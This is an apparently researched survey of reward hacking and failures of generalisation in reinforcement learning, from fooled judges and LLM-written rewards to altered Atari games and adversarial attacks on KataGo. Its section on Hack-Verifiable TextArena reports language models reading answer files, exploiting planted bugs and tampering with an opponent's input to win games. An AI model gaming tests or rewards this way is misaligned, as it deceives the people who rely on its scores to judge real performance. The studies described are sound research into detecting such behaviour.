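Fresh comparisons do not help if the judges are mistaken. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The developers solved this case by adding thick lines to the picture to help judges see depth, but someone had to notice the trick first.

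### Letting a language model judge

A language model can make thousands of comparisons faster than people can. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a 2025 method that uses one this way for the racing game Gran Turismo. A language model writes candidate rewards from a description of the observations and controls. A filter discards the candidates that fit earlier preferences worst, and agents train on the rest. A model that can process video then describes pairs of clips of these agents, and a language model picks the better agent in each pair. A formula like the one above turns the choices into a ranking. The next round starts from the winning agent's reward and a person's comments on it.

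A judge of this kind can also be fooled. Dharna and colleagues report that a NetHack agent sought out drug-induced in-game hallucinations to feign success. A hallucinating character in NetHack sees monsters as other creatures, so a check that relies on the game's display cannot distinguish a real encounter from an imagined one. The robot hand had similarly misled its judges by blocking the camera. This single case does not show how often model judges fail in this way.

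### Letting a language model write the reward

Eureka, a system from 2023, has a language model write the reward as program code and revise it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. The language model received a description of the task and information about the environment, but not the developers' own reward. It wrote eight reward functions, and a separate policy trained on each for a million steps. The policy trained on the best reward succeeded in 89% of attempts, and the one trained on the worst never succeeded. Eureka kept the best reward function, showed the language model how the values of its parts (such as the rewards for reaching and pressing) had changed during training, and asked for an improved version.

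The usual baseline is the developers' own reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that rewards from systems like Eureka typically far surpass it. Part of that advantage may come from many attempts, since a search of five rounds trains 40 policies and keeps the best.

Later systems changed almost every step. Before training an agent on a new reward, CARD (2025) checks whether the reward ranks stored successes above stored failures. REvolve (2025) keeps several groups of rewards and combines good ones, instead of refining only the best one. RDA (2026) has no access to the task's official score and uses a model to rate pictures of the agent's behaviour.

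*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published systems on 21 simulated robot tasks, using the same training algorithm within each group of tasks and, except for CARD, nearly equal training budgets. REvolve did best overall, and the other five performed similarly. Of 30 design choices, only four clearly helped, including giving the language model a summary of the results and keeping each policy from the point in training where its own return peaked. In a test on ten robot-arm tasks with 16 rewards per task, writing all the rewards in one round worked about as well as revising them over several rounds on seven tasks, and clearly worse on three.

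The revisions did not make the rewards more like the developers' own, either. On the robot-arm tasks, the distance from the developers' rewards fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of system and task, and it rose in ten. This distance was also almost unrelated to the policy's score, so rather different rewards can evidently teach the same skill.

These systems automate the trial and error that Booth and colleagues observed, but someone still has to define the score used to pick the winner. If that score is flawed, a better search finds the flaw sooner. On two tasks in which a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the official reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that the reward was at fault, the researchers wrote one policy that hopped while facing backwards and another that rocked in place, and both scored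 about as well as the trained ones. A policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Replacing the official score with a model that watches the robot also has a problem, because images do not show force. Even people's ratings of whether the robot had completed its task agreed well with the official score only when success was easy to see. The correlation was 0.78 for the robot arm, 0.36 for tasks such as scratching and 0.26 for the humanoid. Two of the researchers gave the ratings, and none of the tasks was a game. A game program usually records health, position and score exactly, so a model judging a game-playing agent could receive that information directly.

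### Flaws planted on purpose

Researchers can sometimes measure cheating exactly when they plant the flaw themselves. Osei did this with the cleaning robot that learned to put rugs over dirt. A second version penalized the agent for each rug it used and for still holding dirt when time ran out, so every patch that disappeared from the sensor either went into the bin or led to a penalty. The original agent made two patches disappear and incurred two penalties. The penalized agent used no rugs and made three patches disappear. It put two in the bin and incurred one penalty for still holding the third when time ran out.

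The penalty worked because Osei knew in advance both ways the agent could cheat. It may not account for all of the improvement, because the second agent also trained for longer and drew half of its training examples from demonstrations of cleaning without cheating.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. Their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, measures what finished language models do when they come across an exploit. It does not train the models on the games, so the results cannot show whether rewards in games taught them that behavior.

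Each model plays through a set of commands and can browse a simulated file system. In single-player games, the files may contain the answer, or source code with a bug. In Wordle, for example, the bug fills out a guess that is too short with letters from the secret word. In two-player games, one file reveals the opponent's instructions and another lets the model insert text into what the opponent reads. The researchers planted each exploit, so a program can record its use without a human or a language model having to interpret the play.

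Roth and colleagues tested five models in three single-player games under different conditions. Hacking increased for most models and games when theter games were made harder, for example by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Instructions to follow the rules reduced hacking in all five models, and an explicit ban reduced it further, but not to zero. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost had little effect, though the Claude and Gemini models hacked slightly less when told this.

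To test memory, Roth and colleagues had five models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the earlier games kept in memory. Two of the models never hacked. The other three often played several games before first opening the answer file, but after that they almost always opened it again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that the file's location stays in the model's memory after the first hack. Runs that contain one hack also come disproportionately from the models most inclined to hack.

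In the full benchmark, 12 models played sets of three games. On average, they exploited a bug in 35% of the sets that contained one, read the opponent's instructions in 18%, opened the answer file in 13% and tampered with the opponent's input in 4%. How often a model used one exploit was a poor predictor of how often it used the others. GPT-5.4 never opened an answer file but exploited bugs in 28% of sets, while GLM-5.1 opened answer files in 10% and read the opponent's instructions in 60%.

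These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers hid the exploits. Two of the models opened the Wordle answer file every time when the prompt gave its location, but never when they had to search for it. The prompts also allowed models to use the file system without specifying which files were off limits, and opening the answer file counted as a hack even if the model was only looking around. Some cases leave less doubt, such as a sliding-tile puzzle in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 described an illegal move as "a hack that lets me rearrange tiles freely" and then used it.

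A benchmark of planted flaws also misses any flaw that nobody planted. Roth and colleagues have to assume that the original games have no bugs, but real games often do. In the Riverraid experiment, where Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. These agents earned a high reward while the plane stayed still, and a monitor that checked only for planted exploits would have recorded no hack.

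## Tests on altered versions of the training game

An altered version of the training game is the transfer target most similar to the original and the easiest to study. Researchers train an agent on one version, freeze its network so that it stops learning, change one thing in the game and let the agent play again. If the score falls by more than chance would explain, the change caused the drop.

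To interpret a drop in an agent's score on an altered game, researchers also need to know how hard that game is. Random play provides a baseline, since some changes make points easier for any player to get. Training a new agent on the altered version from the start shows whether the same method can learn it. Testing human players shows whether the change matters to someone who already understands the game.

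### How many levels an agent needs

For years, the standard test for game agents was a set of Atari games, and researchers usually scored an agent on the game it had trained on. An agent that had memorised a good sequence of moves could therefore be mistaken for one that had learned to play. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) used CoinRun to distinguish between the two. In this platform game, a character runs past obstacles from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end, and the coin is the only reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they like and reserve some for testing.

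They trained each agent for the same number of steps, on either a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or an unlimited supply. The table gives the percentage of levels that the frozen agents solved.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
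| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but only two thirds of new ones. With the larger network, training on 4,000 levels almost closed this gap. With the small network, the gap narrowed partly because the agents got worse at their training levels. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those mazes and 87% of new ones, and the gap disappeared only at about 128,000 training mazes.

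In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) repeated the test on Procgen, a collection of 16 games. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In another experiment, the levels came in the same order in every episode, roughly as they do in an Atari game. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests on randomly drawn levels showed that they had learned almost nothing of general use.

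These experiments measure the gap between an agent's scores on training levels and on new ones, but they don't show what causes it. A new level changes both the layout and the image the agent sees, and Procgen often changes the graphics too, so the effects of these changes can't be separated.

### Moving the coin

CoinRun levels differ in many ways, but the coin is always at the right end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels, then tested which goal they had learned by putting the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

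This is goal misgeneralisation, as with the lamp follower in the introduction. Running to the right had earned the same return as getting the coin in every training level, and it was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The two policies earn different returns in those levels, so training can reinforce the right one. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of the level also coped with coins anywhere else.

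The success rate alone could have made the failure look like partial success, because the coin often lies on the agent's way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues accounted for chance encounters by calculating how often an agent would hit the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed the coin slightly less often than this calculation predicts, so the coin may have had a little influence.

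The agents might have been heading for the wall at the end rather than just running to the right. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agents ran through it all 114 times they reached it. But the part of the network that estimates the return from each position gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

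Other tests show how much the result depends on what the training levels left ambiguous. In one maze game, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Both choices fit the training levels equally well, so either one is wrong only if the designers intended the other.

In another game, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

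Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a simple loss of skill by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other is that it has a fixed set of reactions to whatever is in front of it. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns a low reward in the new setting and its paths are more probable under the first explanation than under the second.

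The researchers compared the two explanations on paths they had constructed in a small grid. For paths leading efficiently to the old goal position, the negative logarithm of the probability was 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the reaction explanation, so the goal explanation made these paths about eight million times more probable. For paths that mostly wandered, the figures were 72 and 69, which favours the reaction explanation. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

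### An opponent that stands still

What happened in CoinRun is an example of shortcut learning, in which an agent relies on a cue that predicts the right action in training but isn't essential to the task. The agent may then pursue a wrong goal, or it may play badly once the cue is gone.

Pong contains a clue of this kind. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the game's program controls the enemy paddle, moving it up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below. An agent can therefore estimate where the ball is from the height of the enemy paddle. Maps of the parts of the screen that influence the agent highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible, but they don't show how the agent uses each one.

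In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested this by altering the game. The source code of Atari games is not public, so they edited the console's memory while the game ran. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them to zero turns every car black. Pong stores the height of the enemy's paddle in two cells. Changing one moves the paddle, but changing the other has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step.

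In the "lazy enemy" version, the enemy stands still while the ball approaches the agent and moves again after the agent returns it. A program does this by checking the ball's direction and repeatedly resetting the enemy's vertical position to its previous value. The ball and the agent's paddle behave as before, so an agent that tracks the ball should play as well as it did in the original game.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran the test on six kinds of agent that learn from the screen. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. An agent trained with PPO, a common method that adjusts the policy directly, fell from 18 to −15. Four agents that estimate the return of each action fell to between −13 and −18. Only IMPALA, which also adjusts the policy directly but uses a more complex network, fell only slightly, from 9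 to 6.

Delfosse and colleagues found that PPO agents trained against the lazy enemy from the start scored an average of 18.1 against it, while agents trained on ordinary Pong averaged −12.6. PPO can therefore learn to play against the lazy enemy without the clue, but ordinary Pong does not require it to.

### Why an easier game is a sharper test

An agent's score may fall in a harder version of a game because the agent learned a shortcut, or just because the game is harder, which would probably lower a person's score too. Making the game easier rules out the second explanation, if it really is easier. Blüml and colleagues therefore chose changes that they expected people to cope with, and paid people to play the altered games.

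Their agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames. The main comparison covers 15 games with one change each. These are some of the average scores before and after the change:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: the cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing: the player is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
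| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Each change affects a different transfer factor: new colours alter the observations, stationary cars alter the rules, and the lazy enemy alters the opponent. Changing any one of these was enough to ruin a strong agent's performance.

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play. If g is the agent's score minus the random score for the same version, then

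change = (g in the altered game − g in the original) / |g in the original|

In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 in both versions. The PPO agent's lead over random play fell 85%, from 38.6 points to 5.6, while IMPALA's lead fell 10%.

By this measure, IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other screen-based agents did worse overall. The count appears to include Bowling, even though IMPALA's raw score there rose from 45 to 62, because random play averages about 90 in the altered version. There were also large gains, such as in Asterix, where replacing the main character with Obelix raised IMPALA's score from about 3,500 to 240,000.

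People's average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. Blüml and colleagues suggest that Ms. Pac-Man players were tired or had learned a safe route that the new maze lacked. Either way, the new maze did not make the game easier for people, so the agents' failure there is weaker evidence of a shortcut.

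### How far the human comparison goes

Blüml and colleagues recruited participants online and paid a bonus for high scores. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. The researchers report 128 participants in their description of the study and in the appendix, but 134 in their discussion of the results. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. These exclusions do not explain the figure of 134. With either number, each game had only about nine players.

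That is enough to detect a fivefold gain in Kangaroo, but not small differences. People's change in Pong is +55%, which is only three points, from −15.2 to −12.2. They had so little skill at Pong that they played the altered version only slightly better than the PPO agent did.

The procedure also favoured people. They could keep learning during the 15 minutes on the altered game, but the agents could not. People always played the altered version last, after the most practice. A sample instruction screen for Freeway also included a notice that all the cars were stopped, which the agents could not read.

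Another objection is that people bring a lifetime of experience, while an agent that started from random weights has seen only one game. People already know that a red ball is still a ball and that a parked car is less dangerous than a moving one. The human results are good evidence that most of the altered games were not harder for people, but they do not show how people and agents would compare with equal experience.

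A game that is easier for people may be harder for an agent to learn. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents from scratch on Kangaroo without its dangers and on Donkey Kong without its barrels. The agents scored 0 in both versions, although people scored far higher in them than in the originals. Random play also scores 0 in these versions, so an untrained agent gets no reward to learn from.

The collapse in Kangaroo differs from the one in Pong. The player is supposed to climb to a lost joey, but punching monkeys also earns points, and agents trained on the score concentrated on that. Removing the monkeys removed their main source of points. The collapse is therefore at least partly due to using the score as a proxy for rescuing the joey, and rewarding score caused a similar problem for the NetHack agents that stayed near the entrance. The lazy enemy in Pong is the better test of whether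 agents learned a shortcut, because returning the ball earns points in both versions of the game.

### Changing only the picture

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of changing an agent's observations. The agent plays a simple platform game in which it runs to the right and jumps. Only one visual setting, such as the background colour or the lighting, changes between training and testing. The controls, rules and reward stay the same.

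They prove that, for an agent without memory, such a change can affect the score in only one way. Let P(o | s) be the probability that the game shows picture o when its true state is s, and let π(a | o) be the probability that the agent chooses action a on seeing o. The agent's effective policy in state s is then

π′(a | s) = sum over all pictures o of π(a | o) × P(o | s)

Suppose an agent at the edge of a gap jumps 95% of the time when the background is black and 20% of the time when it is purple. Changing the background from black to purple lowers its return as much as replacing a policy that usually jumps over gaps with one that usually runs into them. The game is no harder, so the whole loss comes from how the agent responds to the color.

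The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test settings in six groups. For each pair, the researchers trained ten PPO agents from different random starting points.

| What changes | Success before | Success after | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and image filters | 83% | 11% | 86.8% |
| Lighting | 82% | 16% | 80.5% |
| Colour of the level's structures | 86% | 32% | 62.8% |
| Background | 90% | 42% | 53.3% |
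| Distracting objects | 81% | 56% | 30.9% |
| The character's appearance | 76% | 60% | 21.1% |

These figures use each agent's best result at any point in training, chosen separately for the old and new settings. A developer who had to pick a version of the agent without testing it on the new setting would probably have seen larger drops.

With new filters, the agents covered only 12% less distance, but they rarely reached the finish. They finished less often than a policy that ignores the screen and constantly runs right and jumps, which succeeds 59% of the time but loses many points for the jumps.

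The order of the groups may not hold elsewhere, because Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a pilot run with PPO, and the group for the level's structures contains only one pair. Covering parts of the training pictures with random coloured patches improved results on seven of the eight hardest pairs, but large gaps remained.

### Whether the agents had a reason to learn more

The most serious objection to all these tests is that training on one fixed game does not reward an agent for learning to handle altered versions. If the background is always black during training, a policy that works only on black earns the full return. Its failure on a purple background then reflects the training data and may not reflect a limit of reinforcement learning.

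KAGE-Bench supports this objection. Agents trained only on black backgrounds lost 98.9% of their success rate when tested on a mixture of purple, lime and indigo backgrounds. Agents trained on red, green and blue lost 18.8% on the same new colours. Agents trained on three background images lost nothing when tested on another image. The method and the game were the same, so a little variety in the training backgrounds removed most of the failure.

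Varied training levels have to break the regularity the agent would otherwise rely on. The CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 different levels and still ran past the coin when it was moved, because it had been at the right end of every training level. A few exceptions may not be enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the reward at random within a region in one corner, and the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Developers therefore have to guess which regularities will fail later, unless they can cover them by training on a much wider range of games.

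The objection also limits what a high score on a fixed game shows. If training on Pong gives an agent no incentive to track the ball, a score of 18 is not evidence that the agent tracks it.

Another way to prevent shortcuts is to give the agent a description of the game's objects instead of the raw screen. A separate program finds the objects and gives the agent their positions or outlines. Blüml and colleagues tested several of these object-based agents, all trained with PPO. Recolouring barely affected most of them. One that receives objects only as plain shapes scored 96 in Boxing before and after the player was turned red, while the screen-based PPO agent fell from 99 to −1.

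Changes to the rules did more harm than changes in appearance. In Freeway, the same kind of agent made 33 crossings with the normal cars and 33 with black ones, but none when the cars stood still. When the dangers were removed from Kangaroo, every object-based agent scored 0. The most robust kind, which chooses its actions with a readable tree of yes-or-no questions about the objects, kept its losses below 30% in nine of the 15 games.

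The object-finding program removes colour, so the agent cannot learn to depend on it. However, the agent still learns its policy under the original rules, so if it has only crossed between moving cars, it has had no practice with stationary ones.

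## Weaknesses of self-play agents in their own game

An opponent can lead an agent into unfamiliar positions without changing the rules, the picture or the reward. Self-play should protect against this, because each copy of the agent gains from any mistake the other makes. Researchers have tested this by training opponents solely to beat one particular agent.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

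KataGo is a public Go program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second agent, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo.

The adversary's network started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. It searched ahead as AlphaZero does, but used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network about any position but could not see its weights. Since an untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo, it first played early, weaker versions. Each time it won often enough, the researchers matched it against a later version, and finally they let KataGo search further ahead.

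The first adversary won because KataGo passed too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo trained with, stones left on the board count even if a human would call them hopeless. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones across KataGo's much larger area, which stopped that area from counting. KataGo passed anyway, and the adversary then won by passing too. Training the adversary to a 99.9% win rate against KataGo without search took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

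Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while further play could still change the result. The adversary lost every test game against the patched program, so they trained another one, which found a different weakness using about 14% of KataGo's training compute.

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with recorded games, shows how the new attack works. The adversary builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring, and the adversary captures all of it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

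The table shows how often this "cyclic" adversary beat the unpatched KataGo. A visit is roughly one position examined during the search for a move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Search helps, but it is too slow to be a practical defence, since 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rates are uncertain because each comes from only 50 games, and the plausible range for the 72% is about 58% to 84%.

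The adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it easily.

### What self-play leaves out

Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. Self-play can get stuck in rock-paper-scissors cycles like this one, but earlier research had suggested that they become rare in games like Go as players improve.

Self-play teaches an agent about the positions that its own copies reach. If both copies evaluate a ring as safe, neither attacks it, so neither learns to defend it. Their games stay even, so the results do not reveal the shared mistake. The adversary is weak in ordinary positions, but it can steer the game towards the few in which it is strong.

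The attack also gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If each player plays Black and White equally often, the minimax value is 0 by symmetry. With 4,096 visits, KataGo's return against the adversary is 0.027 − 0.973 = −0.946, so its exploitability is at least 0.946 out of a maximum of 1, even though it is strong against good opponents.

Some other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which normally beat top professionals. A Go expert on Wang's team learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won once after giving the bot a head start of nine stones.

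The observations, controls, rules and reward were the same as in training, so these tests measure only transfer to a new opponent. A new opponent matters because it changes which positions KataGo has to play.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using hand-made cyclic positions as the starting point for a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this defence and two others would also stop newly trained adversaries.

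The defense based on hand-made positions was still vulnerable to new cyclic attacks and to a "gift" attack. In the gift attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids.

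The second defence trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But the last adversary, another cyclic variant, won 90% of its games after training with 26% as much compute as the defender.

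For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board through small overlapping patches. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large groups. They therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that with 32,768 visits the program plays at the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

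| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
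| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* reports that the cyclic attack's success rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separately trained attack on the arms-race version almost stopped working at 4,096 visits. The 78% success rate against the vision transformer cannot be compared directly with the other figures, because that program needs far more search than KataGo to play equally well.

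The hand-made positions and the arms race largely protected KataGo against the attacks it had trained on, but not against new variations. To a person, the new cyclic attacks differ only in details such as the size of the ring or the stones inside it, and are about equally easy to stop.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's developers have since released their own transformer network. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the network misreads complicated fights less often. This is encouraging, but the vision transformer's losses show that changing the architecture does not guarantee protection from cyclic attacks. A serious test would require training an adversary against the new network.

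Testing a defended agent against old adversaries is a poor substitute for training new ones against it. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports tests outside Go in which six defended agents faced 432 attackers trained with different settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against one defence overlapped little with the strongest against another.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that humans can no longer compete with top programs on even terms.

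Shin Jin-seo received two handicap stones against KataGo, which were worth about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the second game, he chose an opening that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes the deciding game as a contest for territory without a fierce middle-game fight. Shin protected a lead by playing well, and the match was not a test for hidden weaknesses like the one exploited by the cyclic attack, which can win without good play elsewhere on the board.

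### Thousands of public games of Dota 2

In 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five. According to OpenAI's Dota 2 paper, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost 42, to 29 different teams. Many of the wins came when the human team abandoned the game, so they do not show that OpenAI Five could have won if those games had been played to the end.

A high win rate in open play is evidence of strength against the strategies that people usually try. If one strategy always beats an agent but teams try it in only one game in 10,000, there is about a 48% chance that nobody tries it in 7,257 games. An adversary trained against the agent plays far more games, and its training reinforces any strategy that begins to work.

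KataGo's history supports this distinction. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the cyclic weakness before their adversary found it.

Since 29 teams won 42 games against OpenAI Five, at least one of them beat it more than once. The totals don't show whether that team found an exploit or simply played well, or whether a trained adversary would have found a weakness like KataGo's.

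Training an adversary for a game as large as Dota 2 would take a lot of compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less compute and searches for situations where an agent goes wrong without training an opponent.

### Nim and the problem of odd and even

Nobody knows the perfect move in every Go position, so researchers cannot count KataGo's blind spots. They can count an agent's blind spots in Nim, where a short calculation gives the perfect move. Two players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player may take any number of counters, but only from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves available in any position.

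To find the winning move, write each heap in binary and add up the ones in each column. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If any total is odd, the player to move can win by making every total even. Here the only winning move is to take two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, with totals of 2, 0 and 2. The opponent has to change one heap, which makes at least one total odd, and the first player can then make them all even again. Since the empty board has even totals, the first player eventually takes the last counter.

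The parity of a total is whether it is odd or even, and neural networks find it hard to learn because changing a single digit reverses the answer. A player who sees most of a Go board can usually make a fair guess about who is ahead, but in Nim, hiding one heap can make the visible heaps useless for judging the position.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim. Because this training labels every position with the game's final result, a winning position is labelled as lost if the player later makes a mistake and loses. They cite their earlier finding that a modest share of wrong labels can make a network's parity predictions no better than chance. Poor predictions then lead the search to worse moves, and the resulting games produce more wrong labels.

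The first boards had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and later boards added heaps of 11 and 13. The value network estimates whether a position is won or lost.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% |

The 90% accuracy is weak evidence of skill. Only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions are lost for the player to move, so a network that called every position a win would score the same. The agents' choice of moves is better evidence. With five heaps, the policy network picked the right move much more often than random choice would, but with seven heaps it did barely better than chance. From the seven-heap starting position, the agent found none of the three winning moves after more than 4 million simulated continuations.

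Even the five-heap agent had severe blind spots. It gave the winning first move a probability of 97.9%. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to a losing move and almost none to the only winning move, taking seven counters from the heap of 9. The search tried that winning move about once in its first 65,536 simulations.

Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the standard start, and an expert if it finds the best move in every legal position. Suppose a Nim board has one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. An agent can memorise the winning first move, which is to take both counters from the heap of 2, without learning to tell whether later positions have an odd or even number of heaps. Self-play rewards agents for becoming champions, and an adversary looks for positions where they don't find the best move.

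Parity also matters in some chess endgames. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero, a public program modelled on AlphaZero, on a position that works like Nim with heaps of 3 and 2. The program's policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move only 20.7%. However, its value network evaluated the winning move correctly, and a very short search found it. In chess, search can often correct the policy network's errors.

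### Reward, network or data

A wrong reward does not explain these failures. KataGo loses the game when it loses the ring, so the outcome reward already favours defending the ring. After the developers added cyclic positions to its training, without changing the reward, the original attack stopped working. The reward for winning at Nim is just as clear, but it contributes to the noisy labels because the final result is used to label every earlier position.

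The network matters more in Nim. Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with tables that held a separate entry for each five-heap position, and left the rest of the training unchanged. The tables reached about 80% accuracy, and the move-choosing table was about twice as accurate as the policy network. The reward and the games therefore contained useful information that the network had failed to learn. But a table cannot generalise to positions that did not come up in training, so tables would not solve Nim on large boards.

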